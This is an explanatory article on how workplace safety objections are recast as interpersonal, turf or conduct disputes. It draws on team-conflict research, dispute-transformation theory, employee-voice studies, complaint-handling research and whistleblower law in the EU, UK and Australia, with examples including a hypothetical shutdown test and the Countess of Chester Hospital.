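# When safety disagreements are recast as interpersonal or management conflict

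## What a safety disagreement is and what it means to recast one

People who build, test or run hazardous things often disagree about how hazardous they are. For example, a maintenance engineer may think a valve needs another month of tests, or a researcher at an AI company may think a model is not ready for release. A safety objection is a claim by someone inside the organisation that a product, test or decision carries more risk than those in charge accept. The people in charge can respond by looking into the risk. They can also treat the objection as a matter of personality, turf, manner, performance or trust. This second response is called recasting here, whether or not anyone intends it. The term does not imply wrongdoing, because a manager who sees a personal feud is sometimes right.

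A safety objection may be wrong, but unlike most complaints at work, it can be checked. Anyone with the test log can check the claim "This system fails to shut down more often than we agreed", whatever they think of the person who made it. Many real objections are vaguer. "We are moving too fast" has to become a claim about a particular test that the team skipped, or a particular failure that it has not ruled out, before anyone can investigate it. Many objections also mix a fact with a judgement. The team can measure how often a system fails, but someone has to decide how often it may fail. If the organisation never set a limit, testing can't settle the disagreement, but the disagreement is still about risk.

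### Kinds of conflict

Researchers who study teams sort conflicts by what they are about. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, a meta-analysis by Yuan, Yin and Sun, defines task conflict as disagreement over the content and goals of the work, and relationship conflict as incompatibility between people. TU Delft's *5.3.3 Intrateam Conflict*, a lesson for engineers who lead teams, gives differences in personality, norms and values as examples of relationship conflict.

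Researchers later added two types of conflict that are relevant to arguments about territory. Process conflict is disagreement about logistics, such as who does which task and who is responsible for it. Status conflict, which entered the literature in 2012, is a struggle over rank within the group. An office "turf war" is usually a mixture of the two.

Conflicts over task, process, status and personal dislike can all turn up within a minute of the same meeting. "Four of those runs used the wrong software build" is task conflict. "You had no business running that test" is process conflict. "You always have to have the last word" is about status, and probably dislike as well. A colleague who answers that last remark is no longer discussing the software build.

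### The forms recasting takes

Five forms are common. The illustrations are invented.

- Personality: a reviewer says that the brake data are incomplete, and the manager replies that the reviewer has never got on with the design team.
- Turf: a security engineer questions the alarm settings on a hospital monitor, and the head of software complains that the security group wants control of releases.
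- Communication or manner: a technician sends a blunt email about a leaking seal, and the meeting that follows is about the email.
- Performance: a tester who keeps reopening the same fault gets a poor rating for slow delivery.
- Trust: an employee shows test results to an outside auditor, and the employer treats this as disloyalty.

The forms of recasting overlap, but some have more serious consequences than others. A quarrel over tone can end with an apology, while someone found to be untrustworthy tends to lose access to the data and meetings they would need to press the objection further.

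It can also be unclear whether recasting has happened at all. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Another, Mikita Balesni, believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. By its account, the case was about conduct from the start, so there was no safety objection to recast.

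### One test result, two routes

Every form of recasting changes the question people ask, who decides it and what remedy is offered.

An engineer runs a shutdown test 200 times, and in 6 runs the system fails to stop on command. That is a failure rate of 3%, and the team had agreed on a limit of 1%. The engineer reports that the system is over the limit. The project lead disagrees, and suspects that the test equipment dropped the stop signal in some of the runs. Chance could also explain the result, though not very well, because if the true rate were exactly 1% and the runs were independent, only about 1.6% of 200-run tests would have 6 or more failures. So far this is an ordinary task conflict, and both people have reasonable arguments.

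In one case, they take the log to the head of testing, who can hold the release. The head of testing has someone check the equipment and orders 1,000 fresh runs to find out whether the system fails more than 1% of the time. A system at that limit should fail about 10 runs, and one as bad as the engineer fears should fail about 30, so the result will probably distinguish the two. If 9 runs fail, the objection no longer stands, but if 31 fail, the release waits for a repair.

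On the other route, the engineer announces the same result in a meeting in front of the lead's boss. The lead feels ambushed and complains, and the personnel department offers mediation. The question is now how the two can work together. A mediator runs the process, and the remedy is an agreement between them. The lead admits to having ignored several messages, and the engineer accepts that the surprise was unfair. They agree that the engineer will bring results to the lead first and that the lead will reply within two working days. A month later, both sincerely say that things are much better.

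The mediation worked as mediation, but nobody has rerun the test. The mediator had no power to order a rerun and no training to judge one. The release date has not moved, and the only estimate of the failure rate is still 3%. Nobody acted in bad faith, and the lead had a fair complaint about the meeting. The danger is that the file will show the matter as settled, so a director who later asks whether the company dealt with "the issue with the engineer" will be told that it did.

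If the company had sent the quarrel to the mediator and the log to the head of testing, the mediation would not have recast the safety disagreement.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a forum can change the disputes people bring to it comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) described three steps that come before a dispute reaches court: naming, blaming and claiming. One of their examples is a shipyard worker with asbestosis, a lung disease. Naming happens when the worker stops seeing trouble breathing as a normal result of ten years of installing insulation and starts seeing it as an injury. Blaming happens when the worker holds the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claiming happens when the worker tells them so and asks for a remedy. Most injuries never become disputes, but this one does if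 the other side rejects the claim in whole or in part. A delay that the worker takes for resistance counts as a rejection.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that the choice of a court, a mediator or a therapist also changes a dispute, because it fixes "the rules of relevance, cast of actors, costs, delays, norms, and remedies". The three changes in the shutdown example are a shorter version of that list. A successful lawsuit, they noted, usually ends in an order to the opponent, while successful therapy may end in a change in the client. When a company responds to an engineer's report of a failed test by sending the engineer to a communication coach, it is choosing something closer to therapy. Felstiner and colleagues also noticed that a grievance shared by many people can shrink to one person's case, as when a labour dispute is handled through a disciplinary hearing.

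They added that "a transformed dispute can actually become the dispute", because the person who brought it may no longer care about the original problem. This would happen if the engineer left mediation content and stopped asking about the 3%. The theory fits safety objections imperfectly here, because its disputants had suffered the injury themselves and could settle it or let it go. A safety objection usually concerns harm that has not happened yet and would fall on other people, whom the engineer's contentment does not protect. Blaming also fits loosely, because an engineer can report a failure rate without holding anyone at fault, and often the recasting introduces the idea of fault.

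Later scholars have treated the sequence as less fixed. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review Ole Hammerslev co-wrote of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, treats the early stages as a process that returns to earlier steps. It also gives more weight to institutions and to the audiences around the injured person. This view suits workplaces, where an objection may go from technical to personal and back several times before anyone writes it down.

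### The ladder of escalation

An objection has no effect until someone voices it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, problems or opinions to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. Organisational silence occurs when employees widely withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or dangerous.

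Escalation means taking an unresolved objection to a higher or more independent authority. The usual order is a colleague, the manager, an internal channel such as a compliance office or hotline, the board, a regulator and finally the public. Lawmakers generally want people to start at the lower levels. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), encourages workers to report internally first where the channel can reasonably be expected to work and there is no risk of retaliation, but it leaves the choice to them. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up such a channel. In smaller companies, the person who receives the reports may be the head of human resources, who in many firms also hears complaints about colleagues. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells its staff in *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* to advise employees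 to go first to their employer or an appropriate manager.

Workers who disclose a concern to the media face the strictest conditions for legal protection. According to the UK government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* of April 2026, British law protects them only if they reasonably believe the disclosure is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain and behave reasonably in the circumstances. They must also meet one further condition, for instance having already told the employer or a regulator. Protection is easier to get for a disclosure to the employer or a regulator, but such a disclosure may achieve less than it seems to offer, because employers in Great Britain have no legal duty to act on what a whistleblower tells them.

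A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets certain legal conditions, so the law forbids punishing the person who made it. In Great Britain, the worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and that it shows a kind of wrongdoing listed in the law, which includes danger to someone's health and safety. The European Union protects reports of "breaches", meaning conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the law in certain fields. The engineer with the 3% result may not have found a breach, because the team set the 1% limit itself.

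A personal grievance is a complaint about one's own treatment at work, and the personnel department usually handles it. British whistleblowing law does not cover grievances such as bullying unless the case is in the public interest, according to the government's advice to workers, *Whistleblowing for employees*. Real reports often combine a personal grievance with a concern about wrongdoing. Australia's scheme for public officials excludes interpersonal conflict, but a report that includes it can still qualify. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Personal work-related conduct* (2023) gives the example of an official who reports that a colleague wants to favour a spouse's company in a tender, and who also describes a running conflict with that colleague. The agency must normally treat the report as a disclosure, and the protection extends to all of it.

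Retaliation is harm done to an employee for raising a concern. It can also have a chilling effect, making other employees reluctant to speak up after they see what happened to someone who did. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they feared the company's messages about their departure had already had this effect.

### Accurate, mistaken or deliberate

Someone who reads a safety objection as a personal conflict may be right. The evidence for that reading is about conduct, such as friction that began before the objection or complaints from people who had no stake in the release. It has no bearing on the failure rate, and an engineer who is hard to work with can still be right about the 3%. European Union whistleblower law makes a similar separation, since a whistleblower's motives are irrelevant to protection and an honest mistake does not forfeit it.

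A mistaken reading leaves different evidence: the original report, the reply to it and some indication of what the manager had read. Together these may show that someone mistook a technical claim for a personal attack. Showing this doesn't require proof of bad intent, which is often absent.

Deliberate recasting is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires evidence of what people knew and why they acted. When a worker is dismissed or penalized, investigators ask whether the stated reason is a pretext that hides the real one. They look at evidence such as timing and how the employer treated others who behaved the same way. Employers may still discipline or dismiss a whistleblower for reasons unrelated to the report. But because employers hold most of the evidence about their own reasons, the European Union shifts part of the burden of proof to them. Once a worker shows that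 they made a report and later suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation.

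## Why a technical dispute comes to be read as a personal one

When an engineer reports that a system failed 3% of its shutdown tests and the project lead disputes the figure, they also form opinions of each other. The lead may wonder why the engineer is so keen to stop the release, while the engineer may wonder why the lead doesn't want to look at the log. Later, a manager who took no part in the argument will also form an opinion of the engineer, and may have to write the engineer's performance review. Researchers have studied how people in a dispute judge each other and how outsiders judge them, mostly in workplaces where nobody's safety was at stake.

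### How colleagues read one another

Teams that argue a lot about their work tend to have more personal friction as well. Simons and Peterson (2000), in *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, considered three explanations:

- People misread task conflict as relationship conflict. The lead says that the test equipment may have dropped the stop signal, and the engineer hears an accusation of sloppy work.
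- People argue about the task so harshly that they damage the relationship. If the lead shouts at the engineer in front of the team, an engineer who resents it has not misread anything.
- People misread relationship conflict as task conflict. Two colleagues who can't stand each other argue about the test equipment and sincerely believe that the equipment is what divides them.

A manager dealing with the quarrel would want to know what happened, because the right response depends on it. A misunderstanding calls for an explanation, and shouting calls for an apology. If the two people are arguing only because they dislike each other, a technical fix such as new test equipment will not help.

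Simons and Peterson surveyed the executive teams of 70 hotel companies based in the United States, the trade news site Hospitality Net reported. They found that the link between task conflict and personal conflict depended on trust. Executives who thought their colleagues were honest and competent offended one another less when they disagreed about the business. Simons and Peterson took this as support for the idea that people misread task conflict as personal. A remark about test equipment is ambiguous, and a listener who already distrusts the speaker is more likely to suspect a bad motive. Simons and Peterson also found a weak effect that fitted the explanation about harsh tactics.

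The finding about trust doesn't rule out the other explanations. People may forgive a trusted colleague for shouting, so trust could also soften the effect of harsh tactics. Low trust can result from old feuds as well as cause new ones. In a team with that history, someone who suspects a personal motive behind a technical argument may be right.

Trust also has to be fairly widespread in a group to help. Peterson's *Trust us* later described groups in which only some members were inclined to trust others. These groups tended to spiral into distrust, conflict and poor performance.

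*The Importance of Role Ambiguity and Trust in Conflict Perception*, a follow-up to the hotel study, looked at what else people use to guess at motives. Among the 141 managers, professionals and administrative staff it covered, those whose roles were unclear were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive behind a disagreement about work, because they thought the work itself had caused it. If that holds for safety objections, clear job boundaries could make colleagues more suspicious of them. When everyone knows that testing belongs to another department, a designer who questions a test has no obvious reason to do so, and colleagues may look for a hidden one.

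The way people argue may matter more than the weak effect in the hotel study suggests. DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty (2013), in *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict*, combined 45 studies covering 3,218 teams. They separated how much conflict a team felt from how its members handled it, such as by discussing it openly, competing or avoiding the subject. After allowing for the amount of task and relationship conflict, they found that this behaviour explained a further 13% of the differences between teams both in performance and in how members felt about the team. They did not test whether harsh words turn a technical argument into a personal one, so the result supports that explanation only indirectly, but it gives managers some reason to take complaints about manner seriously.

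### What the correlations mean

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have measured the correlation between task conflict and relationship conflict. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the level of one conflict does not help predict the level of the other. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) found an average correlation of 0.54 across 24 results, after correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013), a thesis with a chapter based on a 2012 article with Greer and Jehn, found the same average across 73 results covering 4,845 groups. The two averages are not independent, because the thesis reused most of the studies from the 2003 analysis.

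Among 200 teams, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about 68 of the 100 that argue most about work are also among the 100 with the most personal friction, compared with about 50 if the two were unrelated. This assumes that scores follow the usual bell curve. The other 32 argue about work more than most teams but have less personal friction than most. Differences in task conflict account for about 29% of the differences in relationship conflict.

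These numbers describe teams, not single arguments, so they do not mean that 54% or 68% of technical disputes turn personal. A team could score high on both technical and personal conflict because two members have hated each other for years while the other six have long, friendly arguments about software.

Nobody could use the average to decide what happened in a particular workplace, because the correlation varies widely. In the studies that De Dreu and Weingart collected, it ran from 0.18 to 0.84, which in the imaginary ranking corresponds to a range of 56 to 82 teams out of 100. Yuan and colleagues, whose meta-analysis is the newest and largest, estimated that the true correlation ranges from 0.06 to 1.00 in the middle 80% of settings. At the bottom of that range, the amount of argument about work is almost unrelated to the amount of personal friction, and at the top the two rise and fall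 together exactly.

Task conflict and personal conflict seem to be less closely linked in some settings than in others. De Wit found a weaker correlation in top management teams than in teams lower down, and suggested that senior managers might be more politically skilled or under more pressure to stick to the task. Simons and Peterson's findings on hotel executives may therefore be a poor guide to a group of technicians. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation was also weaker in samples with more task conflict. It was about 0.1 lower when the average level of task conflict was higher by a tenth of the scale. Perhaps people used to technical arguments are slower to take offence at one, but it is equally possible that only teams whose members like each other can argue that much and stay together.

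Part of the correlation comes from how researchers word their questions. The most common questionnaire asks how often people "disagree about the work being done", and then how much friction, anger and emotional conflict there is. An employee who has just had an unpleasant meeting may well think of it when answering both. Yuan and colleagues found that a newer questionnaire, which asks about debates and discussions instead of conflicts and disagreements, gave correlations about 0.6 lower. *Why won't task conflict cooperate?* recommends testing measures that avoid words with negative connotations, because members of teams that work well may not think of their debates as conflict.

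A bigger difficulty in studying recasting is that the people in the conflict are the ones who describe it. Yuan and colleagues excluded studies in which an outside observer judged the conflict, because they wanted to know how team members experienced it. If the project lead mistakes the engineer's 3% result for a personal attack, the lead will report a personality clash, and the researchers will count it as relationship conflict. The engineer may report a disagreement over test data. The researchers will normally average the two answers and cannot tell who was right.

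The studies that De Dreu and Weingart included can't establish whether task conflict causes personal friction, because they all measured conflict as they found it. None created task conflict in some teams to see whether personal friction followed. The correlation between the two would look much the same if technical arguments turned personal, if personal dislikes came out as technical arguments, or if something else, such as a tight deadline, produced both.

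Some evidence suggests that teams perform worse when task conflict is entangled with relationship conflict. De Wit, De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.35 between task conflict and performance in studies where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked, compared with −0.10 where the link was weak. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in 163 samples. Across all their studies, task conflict had only a slight negative correlation with performance (−0.09), while relationship conflict had a stronger one (−0.28).

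But this evidence compares studies, and de Wit warns against concluding from it that a particular team with high levels of both kinds of conflict will do badly. Yuan and colleagues also found that conflict looked more harmful when team members rated their own performance. This research usually measures performance by things like decision quality, financial results or a supervisor's rating. A team that drops a correct objection that its system might fail to shut down, and then delivers on time, could do well on most of these measures until that failure happens.

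### Why some topics won't stay technical

Edmondson and Smith (2006), in *Too Hot To Handle?*, argued that the usual advice to managers, to stick to the facts and leave personalities out of it, works for some topics and not for others. They had studied dozens of management teams and analysed thousands of pages of transcripts, which is a different kind of evidence from the questionnaires.

Edmondson and Smith call a topic "cool" when people share the same goals, the stakes are low or moderate, and facts such as engineering test results can remove most of the uncertainty. A topic is "hot" when the stakes are high, the available facts can't settle the matter, and people start from different values, beliefs or interests. They think relationship conflict is almost inevitable when deeply held values or interests clash.

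The engineer's shutdown result is somewhere in between. The stakes are high, but 1,000 more test runs would probably settle whether the system is over the limit. Other safety objections are clearly hot. Some concern a failure that has never happened or conditions that nobody has tested, as when engineers argued about launching the space shuttle Challenger in colder weather than on any earlier flight. Others concern how much risk is acceptable, which no test can answer. Each side then has to rely on judgement, and people naturally ask whose judgement to trust more.

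Edmondson and Smith's main example is a company they call Elite Systems, which made expensive office equipment and was doing badly. Eight senior managers met to rethink its strategy. Frank Adams, who ran a small and successful subsidiary with cheaper products, said the company was sinking money into its core business without a clear plan. Ian McAlister, who ran the core business, accepted Adams's figures but thought that good products could win a larger market share and that recent investments needed more time to pay off.

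The conversation then broke down in a way that Edmondson and Smith saw repeatedly in their transcripts. The two men began to repeat themselves. Each privately questioned the other's motives, and then his character and intelligence, because he was ignoring what seemed obvious. Eventually they became too emotional to make progress on strategy. Adams told the group that McAlister seemed to be "trying to take certain decisions off the table", somebody made a joke, and they changed the subject. Afterwards both men privately lobbied for support.

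Edmondson and Smith explain this shift with ideas from the psychologist Lee Ross. Naive realism is the conviction that one sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person would see it the same way. People with this conviction tend to conclude that anyone who keeps disagreeing with them is biased, selfish or unreasonable. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain what other people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. For example, a lead may put an engineer's fourth email about failed tests down to obstinacy, while the engineer would say that the release is on Friday and nobody has answered the first three. Edmondson and Smith found that hardly anyone in these situations considered whether their own behaviour might be provoking the other person.

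Suspicion can also be partly justified. McAlister had spent his whole career selling expensive products, and Adams's subsidiary sold the cheap ones that Adams thought were the future. Both had an interest in the outcome, although this didn't make either of them wrong about the market. At another manufacturer in the research, two executives disagreed about whether to market the company's products the same way worldwide. One accused the other of a power grab, and the other replied that the first was hoarding power. By then they were fighting over control, which may have been part of the disagreement from the start.

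Edmondson and Smith chose these episodes to illustrate a pattern, so they are good evidence of how an argument can turn personal but not of how often it does. They advise teams to learn to talk about the strain between their members, because people who suppress it tend to show it anyway in their tone of voice or in veiled criticism. This seems sensible for a debate about strategy, where executives have little to rely on besides one another's judgement. It is less complete for a failed shutdown test, because someone would still have to rerun the test after the team had talked.

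### How a manager judges the person who objects

A manager's opinion of an objector matters more than a peer's, because it can affect the objector's pay, work and chances of promotion. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) examined how managers respond to challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which aims to defend them. Burris found that managers thought less of employees who challenged and were less willing to back their ideas.

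This conclusion rests on three studies summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication*. The first used data on store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. Employees who used challenging voice received worse performance ratings than those who used supportive voice. On its own, this would be weak evidence of unfairness, because employees who are bad at their jobs might complain more, or challengers might raise their concerns disruptively.

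In the second study, Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to act as managers and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported existing practice. They had no history with the employee that could have biased them against the employee, but they rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to adopt the challenger's ideas. The sample was small, and reading about a subordinate is very different from managing one.

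The third study put undergraduates into 51 teams of four. Each student played a role in a small chain of bookshops, such as retail manager or head of operations, and the team had to plan how to supply a new music department. Students who challenged more tended to get lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions. The three studies had similar results in a real company, on paper and in a face-to-face exercise, but none of them was about safety.

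Burris also found that perceived threat and perceived loyalty both helped explain, in different ways, why challengers fared worse. Loyalty is more relevant here because a manager who concludes that an employee is disloyal has turned a disagreement about policy into a question of trust, and may do so without noticing. The second study gave participants no separate evidence of disloyalty, and they inferred it from the challenge.

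A safety objection can be hard to classify as challenging or supportive. The engineer with the 3% result is defending the 1% limit the team had already agreed on, which seems to count as support for existing policy under Burris's definition. But a manager who has promised customers a release date may see the date as the settled policy and the engineer as trying to overturn it. An employee who says "I'm asking us to keep to our own limit" might get a better hearing, although Burris did not test that.

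Speaking up is not always bad for a career. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) studied 7,578 subordinates and 335 managers, looking at performance ratings and who lost their jobs. Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. The sample was far larger than in any of Burris's earlier studies, but this study examined how much people spoke up, while the earlier ones examined what they said. The results can both be true if managers value employees who contribute often but give lower ratings to those whose contributions threaten a plan.

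Managers may also react to bad news itself. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on whether people dislike those who bring it. In one, a research assistant drew a number at random to decide whether participants won an extra $2 (Big Think, *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists*). The person announcing the result could not have been to blame, but participants still found that person less likeable when the news was bad.

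John and colleagues think this happens because people look for a reason when something bad happens by chance, and find one in the nearest person. Their other experiments fit this account. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked the messenger more were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that the messenger had wanted things to turn out badly. In the last two experiments, which varied the messenger's motives, participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

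An engineer who reports a bad test result is in a similar position. But the research assistant only read out a number, while the engineer chose to run the test, stands by the result and wants the company to act on it. A manager therefore has more grounds for suspicion, but has usually known the engineer for longer than a few minutes and has some idea of their motives. The experiments also measured dislike, and a manager can dislike someone without punishing them. Still, they suggest why the surprise announcement in front of the lead's boss went so badly. The lead had no warning and had to guess why the engineer had chosen that moment.

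The research closest to safety objections concerns what management scholars call prohibitive voice, which means warning about things that could harm the organisation. Promotive voice means offering ideas for improvement. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of what happens after employees speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) note that warnings may be riskier for the speaker than suggestions. Pointing to harm can make people upset and defensive, and they may then fail to see that the speaker meant well. An engineer may have the same motive for suggesting a better test rig as for reporting that the current tests are failing, but a manager will probably welcome the suggestion more.

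An engineer would be unwise to rely on friendship with the manager to prevent this problem, despite what Simons and Peterson found about trust. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) studied when employees give warnings and when leaders take an interest in them. They expected employees who were close to their leaders to speak up more, and the leaders to be more receptive to them. "Neither was true," said Charlice Hurst, one of the researchers, in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*. The two studies are not directly comparable, because closeness differs from trust, and executives judging their equals are in a different position from a leader hearing a warning from below.

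It is unclear how far any of this applies to serious safety disputes. Nieberle and Fladerer criticise the research on voice for being vague about who rated an employee's voice and who was supposed to hear it, and for using "endorsement" to cover a wide range of responses by managers. The differences between those responses matter a good deal for a safety objection, because a manager can praise an engineer for speaking up, agree that the concern is valid and still release the system.

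Nieberle and Fladerer also describe how, when a manager feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, co-workers who see this may think less of the person who made it. Colleagues could come to regard the engineer as a troublemaker in this way without having quarrelled with the engineer or read the test log. If the manager later asks them whether the engineer is difficult to work with, some may say yes.

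## How complaint procedures turn a safety concern into a personnel matter

A manager who finds an engineer difficult may change their mind a week later, but if the company opens a case called "working relationship, test team", that name stays on the file. People who have never met the engineer will use that name to decide who should read the engineer's report and what would count as resolving it. A typical complaint procedure has five steps: intake, classification, assignment, investigation and closure. A safety concern can lose its technical content at any of them, even when everyone does their job properly.

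### From report to closed file

Suppose the engineer whose system failed 6 of 200 shutdown tests gives up on the project lead and emails the company's complaints channel. The engineer attaches the test log and also mentions that the lead ignored three messages and was rude in a meeting.

At intake, a personnel officer copies the email into a form with boxes for the complainant, the person complained about, the dates and the witnesses. The form has no box for a failure rate, so the officer summarizes the email as "Employee feels that the lead does not listen to concerns about testing." The summary is true, but it leaves out the failure rate, the part that anyone could check.

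The officer then has to pick a category. At this company, "health and safety" has always meant hazards like wet floors and broken chairs, so the officer picks "conduct". Conduct cases go to an adviser who is good at interviewing people in a dispute but does not know whether faulty test equipment could explain six failures. The adviser interviews the engineer, the lead and two colleagues, and finds that the lead should have answered the messages. The lead apologises and the engineer accepts. The company's statistics count the case as closed within a month to the satisfaction of both sides.

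If each of the five steps independently kept a concern's technical content nine times out of ten, only 59% of concerns would reach the end with that content intact. In practice the steps are not independent, because a wrong category makes a wrong assignment likely. Later steps seldom restore the lost content, since an adviser who receives the summary without the log doesn't know the log exists.

### What complaint handlers said they were doing

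An influential study of how internal procedures affect complaints is about civil rights. American law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, and employees can take a complaint to a government agency or a court. Many large employers also have their own complaint procedures. In *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) asked what happens to a legal right when the employer's own staff handle complaints about it. They published a later version of this working paper in 1993 as *Internal Dispute Resolution*.

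The researchers interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in two counties of a Midwestern state. The employers included two hospitals, a bank, a college, a utility and a welding company. Each person had handled at least five such complaints for their employer, and the interviews lasted about two hours.

Nine of the ten said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having the procedure. All ten also said that paying attention to discrimination was simply good management. One wanted "a win-win environment" in which managers fixed problems early and people stayed productive, and compared repairing a working relationship to recycling. These are decent aims, but a court's aim is to decide whether the employer broke the law.

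All ten employers could hold a formal investigation, in which the handler interviewed the people involved, decided whether action was needed, and provided or recommended a remedy. Eight also offered mediation, and five offered informal counselling. Lawyers rarely took part. Most handlers accepted hearsay, though several were wary of relying on it without corroboration, and they generally ignored the courts' rules about which side has to prove what. Two said that, if anything, they put the burden of proof on the employer, which is more favourable to the employee than the legal rule. Six handlers said cases usually took no more than two weeks.

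The law had little direct influence on how handlers judged a complaint. Edelman and colleagues concluded that the procedures aimed to settle complaints quickly and to the employee's satisfaction, whatever their legal merit. According to the 1993 article, handlers tended to recast discrimination claims as ordinary managerial problems. An employee who complains about a biased supervisor might be transferred to another department without anyone deciding whether the supervisor discriminates. The transfer ends the problem for that employee but changes nothing for the supervisor's other staff.

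Edelman and colleagues also saw benefits in this. An internal procedure can help someone whose complaint is fair but would fail in court. They cite research showing that plaintiffs won only 21% of job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. In an earlier survey, only 29% of people who said they had faced discrimination at work had done anything about it, so an easier procedure might bring in complaints that people would otherwise keep to themselves. The drawback is that nobody publicly declares a practice illegal, and the next employee has no ruling to rely on.

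The sample was small and not random, and it left out supervisors who settle complaints themselves. The handlers were also describing their own work and may have made it sound more thorough and impartial than it was. This matters less for the main finding, because handlers trying to impress the interviewer would more likely have exaggerated their attention to the law than played it down.

### Does the finding apply to safety?

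The study did not follow any safety objections, so applying its findings to them is an inference. One reason to think the findings apply is that the handlers' motives had little to do with discrimination itself. An employer also wants to avoid lawsuits and maintain working relationships when an employee complains about a failed test, and the same department may well receive the complaint.

Edelman and colleagues also discuss critics of informal dispute resolution, who argue that a claim about rights applies to everyone in the same position, while a claim about needs can be met by satisfying one person. Treating a claim about rights as one about needs harms safety even more than civil rights, because satisfying the person who complained does nothing for the people at risk.

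Several handlers said in the interviews, however, that their policies required them to investigate certain allegations, typically of illegal or unsafe conditions, whatever the employee wanted. These employers had recognised that an employee who reports a danger should not be the one to decide whether the matter is dropped. The rule helps only if someone has already noticed that the complaint is about danger, and it doesn't guarantee that the investigator can read a test log. A failure rate is much easier to check than a supervisor's prejudice, so a safety claim should be harder to lose, as long as the evidence stays with the complaint.

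### Why sorting is hard

National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, to whom staff can bring any kind of concern. The National Guardian's Office, which was set up to lead and support the guardians, counted about 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024. About 19% of cases included an element of patient safety or quality of care, 32% worker safety or wellbeing, 20% bullying or harassment, and 39% other inappropriate attitudes or behaviour.

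These shares add up to about 110% because guardians can record several elements in one case. The totals don't show how many cases combine patient safety with behaviour, which could be all of the patient safety cases or none. The totals also depend on how guardians classify what they hear. If a nurse reports a dangerous drug chart and the guardian understands it only as a row with the pharmacist, the guardian will record it as behaviour.

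About four in five of these cases had no recorded patient safety element. A busy person who assumes the next report is about behaviour will usually be right, and so gets little practice at noticing reports that involve safety.

Some mixed reports, like the engineer's email, are easy to divide between two departments. A nurse's report that a surgeon shouts at anyone who questions a dose is harder to divide. The shouting is a conduct problem, but it is also the safety hazard, because staff who are afraid of the surgeon may let a wrong dose through. If the hospital sends the complaint about shouting to one office and asks another to look for dosing errors, the second office may find none on record because nobody dared to report them.

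People also tend to describe what happened to them. An employee who has had an upsetting week may write three paragraphs about a manager's tone and one line about a missing guard rail. A reader who classifies the report by which topic takes up the most space will misfile it as a personnel complaint.

### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers also have to sort reports, because they don't want whistleblower protection to cover every quarrel at work. The preamble to the European Union's whistleblower directive allows member states to send interpersonal grievances to other procedures, but only if they affect the reporting person exclusively. A member state could therefore redirect a report about a feud between two engineers, unless the feud was over a machine that might injure a customer. To be protected, a report about the machine would still have to concern a breach of the kinds of law that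 the directive covers.

Australia has excluded "personal work-related grievances" from its protection for company whistleblowers since 2019. These are matters about a person's own job that affect them personally, such as a conflict with a colleague, a refused promotion or a disciplinary decision. The exclusion does not apply if the information has significant implications for the company beyond the person reporting it, or if the complaint is about retaliation for an earlier disclosure. A report can contain a grievance and still qualify for protection, as it can under the Australian scheme for public officials.

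These distinctions give both sides a reason to prefer one label. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work may present a grudge as a disclosure. An employer has reasons to prefer calling a report a grievance. If the report counts as a disclosure under the European rules, the employer must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer calls it a grievance, the personnel department can usually follow its ordinary procedure, which often means telling the accused person who complained.

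The employer is normally the first to label a report a grievance or a disclosure, and it can choose the more convenient label without acting in bad faith. An officer with forty open cases has a reason to prefer the category with fewer deadlines. But the label does not bind a court. If a judge later decides that the "grievance" was a disclosure, an employer that revealed the reporter's name or punished the reporter may have broken the law. Most reports never reach a judge, though, so the officer's choice usually stands.

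### The Countess of Chester Hospital

The best-documented recent case of a safety concern meeting a grievance procedure comes from the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. It is unusually difficult because the concern was about a colleague. *Thirlwall Inquiry* (Lowden, 2026) reports that Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit for newborn babies, is in prison for the murder of seven babies and the attempted murder of seven others. Juries convicted her at trials in 2023 and 2024, and the courts have rejected her attempts to appeal. The convictions still stood in September 2026, when the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a possible miscarriage of justice back to the appeal court, was considering the case, according to *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026).

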